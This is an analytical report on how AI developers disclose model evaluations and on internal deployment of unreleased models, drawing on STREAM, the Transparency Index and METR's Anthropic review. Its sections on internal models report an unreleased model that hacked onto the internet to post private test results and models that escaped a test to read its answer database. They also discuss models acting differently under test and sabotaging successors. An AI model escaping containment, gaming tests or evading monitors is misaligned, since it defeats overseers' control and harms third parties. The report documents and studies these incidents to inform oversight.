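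The operators, now called Arena, have since changed some of the rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force at the end of April, providers can still test several variants privately and withdraw them. If a provider later releases one of these variants, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A provider offering early access through Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the released version differs. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score and set a firm limit on private variants, such as three at a time, but the policy does neither.

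Votes collected after a company chooses a variant correct for luck in the earlier scores, because errors in the new votes are unrelated to the company's choice. They don't correct for a company training its model to please Arena's voters. System cards rarely correct even for luck, since developers seldom repeat their tests on new questions after choosing which model to release.

### Scores that change after publication

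Astra's launch also gave outsiders a rare chance to see a company revise its reported scores. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found that Astra's rate of false claims on an internal test was first given as 4.2 per cent, then as 2 per cent when the company republished the post, and later as 4.2 per cent again. GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score on a hacking test rose from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent. OpenAI then said it was considering going back to 5.5 because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

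An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, software and run, and that the company had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured competitors. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was not surprised by the late changes but wanted companies to explain what they had altered. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected OpenAI of rerunning tests under different conditions to get better numbers, a practice known as "benchmaxxing".

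Reuel and Hardy also noticed that the system card did not give the number of questions in the internal test. With 100 questions, a rate of 4.2 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, so a fall to 2 per cent could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.2 points, and such a fall would need another explanation.

### From a score to a sentence

Safety frameworks often describe dangers in words, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Tests produce scores, so the developer has to decide which score meets the description. A developer that sets this threshold after seeing the result can find reasons to put it just above the score. If the developer sets the threshold beforehand but keeps it private, readers cannot check whether the developer later changed it.

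A score near the threshold also needs a margin of error. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 50 per cent and its model scores 47, with a standard error of 3 points. The developer could truthfully say that the model scored below the threshold, but without other evidence, there is about a one-in-six chance that the model's real ability is above it.

Developers also choose what to compare a score with. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's chemistry and biology results with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test. Still, "better than our previous model" and "as good as an expert" would give a regulator very different impressions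 of the same score. Readers can't always make their own comparisons from old cards, either. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that results from earlier cards were generally not comparable with its new ones, because it changes its tests and grading over time.

In a system card's conclusion, "we found no evidence that the model can do this" is a much weaker claim than "we found evidence that it cannot", though a hurried reader may treat them as equivalent. A worse test makes the first claim easier to make truthfully. However, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. OpenAI went further with Astra, stating that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Readers of any such conclusion still cannot see the drafts or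 tell whether the company's own experts disagreed about it.

### A standard for reporting

Developers who followed STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, would disclose many of these choices. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under the standard, developers should report the exact model version they tested, the safeguards in place, the elicitation methods, and the number of questions and runs. They should state which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and what evidence would change their conclusion. They should also report how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements over what the results mean.

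The STREAM standard lets developers withhold details that could help an attacker. A developer can show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement in the system card. STREAM's criteria cover only how clearly a developer reports a test, so a poor test could still meet all of them.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to review the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed; some companies had published none for their leading models. For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one met it fully. Individually, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, Claude's met 11 of 23 and Gemini's met 5 of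 19.

None of the three met the other seven criteria, which include a sample question from the test, full details of elicitation and specific conditions that would prove the conclusion wrong. A sample question would take little effort to provide. Without one, readers could not tell whether the 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" in Anthropic's private test of Claude Opus 4 required textbook facts or complex planning.

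Reed and his co-authors had all helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. To limit bias, two of the authors usually scored each test independently, and they invited the companies to object. Companies may have improved since, though Reuel and Hardy's complaint about Astra was about a basic item on the STREAM list. A newer scheme, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), asks developers to explain how their choice of model and elicitation could affect scores and rankings.

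### When AI systems help write the cards

AI systems already do some of the work of producing published test results. For example, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade answers from Anthropic's models on a healthcare test. An automated grader may favour answers in its own style, so STREAM asks developers to describe the grader and say whether they compared its grades with those of human graders. As AI systems do more of the analysis and drafting, developers may publish conclusions that nobody at the company has properly checked.

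The risk may be greatest when AI systems are only fairly good at drafting system cards. Authors will not rely on obviously bad drafts, and reliable ones would need less checking. But if the drafts are fairly good, a hurried team may accept a fluent summary that omits a failed run or presents a doubtful result as firm. Such errors could make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, but a system asked to help justify a release will probably err towards reassurance. There is a further conflict of interest if the model being tested helps to write its own card, especially if it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

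AI systems could also improve system cards. They can repeat experiments, vary the prompts and read every transcript, while human staff might have time to read only a few. Readers can't tell from the published text which of these things AI systems did. A developer could disclose which parts of the analysis and text AI systems produced, and give an outside reviewer enough transcripts and code to check a sample of the results.

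## Late, missing and thinner reports

Outsiders can question the tests in a system card only if the developer publishes the card. In 2023 and 2024 the leading developers promised governments that they would report on their most capable models, but these promises were not legally binding.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). They agreed to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. According to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), each report was to cover the safety tests, serious limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of deliberate attempts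 to make the model misbehave. Companies could leave out results on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

The UK government announced a second set of promises on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in early 2025, and be open about how it carried the framework out. The companies could withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit, but they were to share the detail with their home governments. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing risks.

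Neither set of promises included a deadline for reporting on a new model. Each company decided for itself whether a model was more powerful than the state of the art and whether a result was too sensitive to publish.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025, advertising that the model led common tests "by meaningful margins", but published no model card. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn found that the report still had not appeared a week later.

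Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the model's launch. In it, the company said it would issue one detailed technical report per model family, and that the report for the 2.5 series would come after the series became generally available. It also said it would soon issue a separate report on dangerous capabilities. A longer report followed in late June.

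Google had called the March release a "preview", and *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the company published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. The label therefore delayed the report even though the public could already use the model and was exposed to its risks. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology also worried that if Google reported only once per model family, it might publish no separate results for versions adapted to coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

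In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they also objected to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, which it had taken five months to confirm.

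Whether Google broke its word is less clear than the letter suggests. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes the argument that the White House commitments did not require a report on the day of release. That reading is fair, since the commitments gave no date. But a safety report is most useful to outsiders when a model is new, and for weeks they could not tell whether Google had found a dangerous capability, or even looked for one. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it and to publish its reports on a fixed timetable. Those rules would have made it clear whether the report was late.

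OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same spring and said it would not publish a safety report. The company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, scored higher on many tests. This fits the White House wording, which covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. The argument is weaker on safety, because a model can be less capable than its developer's best and still be useful to an attacker. Without a report, outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that GPT-4.1 is not useful in this way.

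That year, OpenAI also published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after releasing the tool. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) says Meta issued no technical report for the model.

Journalists write about missing reports and rarely about punctual ones, so these cases do not show how often companies failed to report.

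### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tried to measure disclosure more systematically. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its flagship model. A company gets one point for each question on which it publishes enough information. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 questions on what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use and effects.

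Two researchers score every answer independently and discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed on 89 per cent of the 1,300 answers. Each company then sees its draft score and can object or publish more information. This step raised the average score by almost 10 points.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Who compiled the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
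| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 (40.69) | 95 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from having companies compile the evidence themselves. In filling in the researchers' form, they made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of approached companies that submitted a report fell from 74 per cent for the 2024 edition to 30 per cent a year later. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

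IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Companies did worst on the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15 per cent of the available points. They earned 25 per cent for data on how people use their models, 26 per cent for computing and 29 per cent for the models' impact. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing important about the environmental cost of building their models.

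### How much of the fall is real

The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the set of companies changed. In the published scores, the nine companies included in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. The five that dropped out had averaged more than 60, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. So roughly 3 of the 17 points came from companies leaving, 8 from companies joining, and 6 from lower scores at the companies that stayed.

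Large gains at two companies also lower that last figure. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while the other seven fell by about 15 on average. Mistral dropped from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35.

The questions changed too. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the remaining 36 from old ones. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. Other changes made points easier to get. For instance, companies need to name only their five largest data sources, and can get credit for saying that a supplier holds a figure they lack. The overall effect of the new questions on the nine companies' scores is therefore uncertain.

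Mistral and Anthropic also wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the researchers to compile them in 2025. That may have lowered their scores, since only a company's own report can include unpublished facts. Reports that companies wrote averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those the researchers compiled, though companies that write their own may be more open to begin with.

But some of the decline is real, because companies stopped publishing facts they had published before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta had disclosed using 16,000 chips for an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours.

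### Low scores and hidden capabilities

The information missing in those three cases would not help a government judge whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. The table below separates the indicators on data and computing, including data workers' conditions and environmental impact, from those on capabilities, risks and safeguards. The subtotals come from the percentages that Wan and colleagues published.

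| Company | Total (of 100) | Data and computing (of 26) | Capabilities, risks and safeguards (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 26 | 12 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 8 |
| Google | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 7 | 4 |
| Meta | 31 | 7 | 3 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI scored lower than Google overall but earned twice as many points on capabilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI lost the most points on data and computing, where secrecy protects them from competitors and, for data, from copyright suits. Google told the researchers that computing figures could reveal its methods to rivals and help people reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic's entry lists the information as proprietary for 27 indicators.

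The result most relevant to selective disclosure is that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help sell a model, whereas risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. Only two companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a model's score came from memorised answers.

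The researchers award a point for publishing results but cannot see results that a company withholds. A developer could get full marks on capabilities and risks while leaving out its most alarming test or keeping a stronger model to itself. A developer's total score, high or low, therefore doesn't prove whether it has been candid about its capabilities.

IBM's score is also a poor guide to what a frontier developer would find easy to publish. IBM estimates that it spent $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions, so IBM has less to lose if others copy its work. Like Writer and AI21 Labs, it also sells mainly to businesses, which may insist on knowing where the training data came from. Still, IBM's score shows that at least one company can answer these questions.

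### The record in 2026

The index has no scores yet for the models of 2026. In mid-October, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described it as in its third edition, which covers models such as o3 and Claude 4. Training data remains poorly documented even for models that anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable downloadable models and found that none included the information about training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

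OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra, though critics complained about missing details and revised scores. That is better than publishing none, as with GPT-4.1. But OpenAI justified that omission by saying GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and Astra is its flagship, so the card doesn't show that OpenAI has changed its policy. California's law on frontier AI transparency also took effect in January 2026, which makes it harder to tell what companies would have published voluntarily.

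According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), no company received a grade above C+ in the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, and the evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments.

The institute grades how safely companies behave, while the Stanford-led team counts what they publish, so a company that clearly published a weak safety policy could gain points from the team and lose marks from the institute. The institute also campaigns for stricter regulation, and its letter grades depend more on the evaluators' judgement than yes-or-no answers do. Its complaint about changed commitments is easier to check than a grade, because anyone with both versions of a policy can compare them. A company that weakens a commitment before it becomes inconvenient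 can truthfully say that it complies with its current policy.

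## Models used inside a company before or without public release

The reporting promise that companies made at the White House covered only public releases, so it didn't require them to report on models they hadn't released. Outsiders may not know that a model exists until its launch, even if the developer's staff have been using it for months. The *release lag* is the time between a model's first wide use within the company that developed it and its public release.

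An AI model can cause harm before it has any customers. Reporting at release suits most products because their main danger is to the customer, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives the examples of crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that researchers often work with versions that lack the public model's guardrails, and that an employee could misuse these versions or an outsider could steal them. A model that writes much of its developer's code could also corrupt the experiments used to develop its successor. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that companies have often not deployed their internal safeguards.

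### Why companies hold models back

Some delay between training and public release is unavoidable, because a newly trained model still needs work. According to Mowshowitz, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap in ability between an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and the final one. Developers also have to build filters and monitors against misuse. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, adds the user interface, arrangements with cloud partners, legal review, publicity, and extra training in skills that customers want, such as designing slides. The developer's own researchers can start using the model without most of this work.

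Serving a model to customers also takes chips that the company could use for research. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing power probably influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, alongside the danger of hacking. It cites OpenAI's decision two weeks earlier to close its video generator, Sora, which was reportedly costing about $1 million a day. OpenAI said it needed the chips for business customers and for an unreleased model.

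A company that withholds a model loses sales, but Patel expects those sales to matter less over time. If a company believes it will earn far more by being first to build superintelligence (AI much more capable than people), it has little reason to put effort into selling today's models. It may also fear that releasing models that replace more workers will bring a government crackdown. Patel's prediction may be wrong, but a company with these incentives could keep a model private long after testing ends.

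Outsiders can seldom tell which reason decided a particular case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists the Mythos delay among the decisions that cost his company money for the sake of safety. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced several of them.

### Three cases from 2026

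Anthropic announced *Claude Mythos Preview* on 7 April and said it had no plans for a wide release. It had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It therefore gave access to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could repair the flaws first (Mowshowitz, *Claude Mythos #2*).

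Anthropic also published a system card for Mythos Preview, although the public could not use the model. Mythos Preview scored 77.8 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 53.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model. R&D World notes a complaint from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for any of its hacking tests, so readers could not tell how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Anthropic also wrote that human researchers had made the advances behind the model without significant help from AI. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, quotes the company's admission that this evidence was "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. Anthropic gave more detail to outside reviewers.

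Most Anthropic employees could use an early version of Mythos from late February, about six weeks before the company announced it. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The public learned of the model's abilities in April and of Amodei's estimate of the lost lead in October because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

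In May, OpenAI publicised an unreleased model's achievements in mathematics. In July it disclosed that it had withdrawn the same model from internal use over safety concerns. Among other incidents, the model had been told to keep its test results private but had hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened and two months after the May announcement, which would mean that the incident came before the announcement. The announcement did not mention any misbehaviour, though OpenAI's staff may not have understood the incident by then.

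OpenAI still deserves some credit. Transformer notes that no law required it to withdraw the model, and the withdrawal slowed its research. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at the company, said it had since improved its safeguards and put the model back into internal use. Outsiders learned of the problem, the improved safeguards and the model's return from OpenAI and its staff, and could not check whether the safeguards worked.

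*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which OpenAI published in October, presents 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians could verify those results without access to the model. OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. These successes are strong evidence of the model's mathematical ability, but they don't show how often it failed or how much computing each success took, and they reveal little about whether it could break into a computer network.

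### Anthropic's internal models on one chart

Each of these cases concerns a model that a company chose to discuss. METR obtained a more continuous record when it examined Anthropic's data between August and October 2026. Its report, published on 5 November, charts the company's public and internal models, placing each internal model at the date when most employees could use it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models by codename. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October.

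Anyone who studied only the company's released models would have underestimated how much its progress had sped up. Mowshowitz writes that a reader could argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same, but he thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included. The internal models also explain why METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, when Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

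The chart's vertical axis shows Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many tests into one number. Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch combines 37 tests and that Anthropic probably uses a larger set of internal ones. Some of Anthropic's tests are private, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's and outsiders cannot recalculate them.

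Both indexes rely on *item response theory*, a method that examiners use to compare candidates who took different papers. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, and k is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer finds the values of c, d and k that best reproduce all the known scores, and c, after rescaling, becomes the model's index number.

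A 5-point gap on the index can look large on one test and small on another. If k is 0.2 and the weaker model scores 50 per cent on a test, a model 5 points better would score 73 per cent. On an easier test where the weaker model scores 90 per cent, the better one would score 96 per cent. The index corrects for this, which makes it more useful than any single test for comparing models over a long period. But it covers only tasks that someone can specify and grade, so METR warned that it might exaggerate real improvement.

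### From points to months

In November 2026, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* used METR's chart to calculate the daily gap between Anthropic's best internal model and its best public one from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic rolled back Claude Fable, its public counterpart to Mythos.

The gap widens when employees get a new model and narrows when the public gets one, so an average of 5 points could also mean a gap of 8 points for half the period and 2 for the other half. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Mythos Preview scored about 161 and Opus 4.6 about 153, judging by eye from Anthropic's graph. Anthropic's customers may therefore have been up to 8 points behind its staff in March, or somewhat less if the early version of Mythos was weaker.

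To convert a gap in points to time, divide it by the yearly rate of progress:

time = gap / rate

At 15 points a year, 5 points corresponds to 4 months. The rate is a round number used for illustration, close to the 15.5 points a year that Anthropic had estimated for its models before Mythos. METR did not make this calculation.

How many months a gap in points represents depends heavily on the rate of progress. In one of Anthropic's estimates, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year after Opus 4.5, and in another, from 15.7 to 67.4 after Opus 4.6. A gap of 5 points is about two months at 28.8 points a year and less than one month at 67.4. The fastest rate deserves little weight, since it depends mostly on one large jump in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But if Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast in 2026 as before, as METR estimates, the public was on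 average about two months behind its staff, and those two months contained as much progress as four months did before.

Faster progress widens the gap between internal and public models even if companies release models as promptly as before. With a four-month release lag, the gap is 5 points when progress is 15 points a year and 10 points when it is 30. A company would have to halve the lag to keep the gap at 5. Patel makes the same argument and also expects the lag to grow, because the work of releasing a model slows research. If the lag doubled along with the rate of progress, the gap would quadruple to 20 points.

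Brinton's figure compares Anthropic's models only with each other. Other companies' public models may be better than Anthropic's, so the gap between what its staff have and what anyone can buy could be smaller than 5 points. This matters particularly for Mythos, because Mowshowitz recounts an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who converted the Mythos score to Epoch's scale and concluded that Anthropic had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. Other researchers dispute whether that conversion is meaningful. Brinton's comparison is useful for judging how long a given developer keeps its work private, but a government that wants to know what attackers can already use should look at the best public model from any company.

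### Release before research

Brinton proposes that developers use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Outsiders could then study any model used to help build the next one, and a developer that wanted its researchers to have a better model would have to release it publicly. Brinton thinks this would cost companies little revenue and preserve the American lead over China, but would not slow progress enough by itself.

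Amodei wants the law to make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, but he would not require them to release it. Two days after he published this proposal, Patel suggested amending it to require that a model be public for at least 90 days before anyone uses it to build a successor. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which staff may still use the model for safety and security research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. A public release is easier to check because everyone can see the date, but an inspector would still need internal records to know which models the researchers had used.

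The obvious objection to Brinton's rule is that it would push developers to release risky models. A developer with a model like Mythos Preview would have to offer it to the public or make its researchers work with an older one. Safety testing would also slow research, giving managers a new reason to cut the tests short.

Patel answers that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor. He argues that if a company's monitors cannot catch the model helping someone make a bioweapon, they cannot be trusted to catch it sabotaging the next generation of models. He also stresses that companies could take as long as they needed to add safeguards before release.

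His answer works better for models that might act against their developer's wishes than for models that people might misuse. The former are dangerous in a research centre, where they may have access to code, computing power and the next model's training data. But the danger from Mythos Preview was largely that hostile users could misuse it. Anthropic can identify its employees and record what they ask, but it cannot vet the whole public, and a determined stranger may need to get past the filters only once. The company could therefore reasonably consider a model safe enough for its staff but too dangerous for everyone else.

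Allowing a restricted release, like that of Mythos Preview, would reduce this danger, but most of the outsiders Brinton wants to inform would not have access. Patel also suggests that released models might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use them to catch up. Users could not then measure the ability that makes internal use most worrying.

### Ordinary testing or a private lead

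A more innocent explanation for the release lag is that manufacturers routinely test products before they sell them. A few months is not long for a product as complicated as a frontier model, and the UK institute's results suggest that Mythos Preview was still improving when outsiders first tested it. Anthropic also continued to release models, including Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. If the public gets each model within a few months, a gap of 5 points may just be the normal difference between models in development and models on sale.

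Tests inside an AI company can affect people outside it. In July, OpenAI reported that its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from an isolated test and broken into a database containing the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that this was like a new aeroplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. The comparison is a good argument for reporting serious accidents during testing, but it does not show that companies are prolonging tests to keep a lead.

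How companies use models before release would be better evidence of why they wait. If the delay is mainly for testing, it should stay about the same length unless testers find new problems. In that case, most models should also eventually reach the public, with fixes that explain the delay. If companies are keeping a private lead, finished models should stay internal for longer, and researchers should use them to build at least one successor before outsiders can try the originals.

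The public record supports parts of both views. The Indian Express links Anthropic's faster progress to its unreleased models, so the company has been doing more with them than testing. But most staff were using AI as an assistant, which would also happen during an innocent delay. The codenames in METR's report make the lag harder to measure, because readers cannot tell whether Model 2, for example, went on sale four days later under another name or is still private.

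A company could clear up much of the uncertainty about its internal models without revealing how it trains them. For each model, it could publish the dates when most staff gained access and when it finished its safety tests, any release date, and the share of internal use that went to research on future models. It could publish the dates after release, when they would be of little use to competitors. For a model it never released, the company would need a reporting deadline, or outsiders might never learn that the model had existed.

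## What METR saw at Anthropic and what the public was shown

Outsiders usually have to infer what a company does with its unreleased models from what its staff choose to mention. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine company records, on condition that Anthropic could remove confidential material from what METR published. METR was investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

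METR published two documents on 5 November 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed what the company had written about the same subject in August.

### Eleven weeks of access

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to a blog summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, counts of code written, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards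 Potential RSI in 2027*, is only an outline because Anthropic redacted the detailed list.

METR is funded by donations, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, and Anthropic paid it nothing. Anthropic did give METR free tokens (the units by which AI firms charge for using their models), which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

METR's interviews covered a wide range of subjects agreed in advance, but not the most sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so it relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded for them. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable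 and making them safer.

METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Refusing payment doesn't remove that pressure, because an evaluator can evaluate much less without access.

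### How much faster

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, meaning ones that a computer program or a language model can grade. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and wrote that it would not be surprised if the factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

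The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, the company's scores on it rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

Brinsa points out that that interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the test tasks. A different assumption can stretch one part of the scale and compress another. METR tried several alternatives, most of which fitted the data about equally well, and the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

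Bot Mutiny also reports that the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A small error in the earlier figures would be enough to explain the difference. Suppose Anthropic's score rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 28.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier rate was really 20 points, the ratio falls to about 1.4 with no change in the later rate.

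METR listed other reasons it might be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. In the other direction, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had at times understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

### What AI contributed

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and stressed that this was a subjective judgement.

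The 80 per cent figure means little without the estimate of Anthropic's overall speed-up, which is itself uncertain. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, AI would have added 0.8 of the old rate, and without AI the company would have progressed at 1.2 times the old rate. If the true factor was 1.3, AI would have added only about a quarter of the old rate, and if it was 3, AI would have added 1.6 times the old rate.

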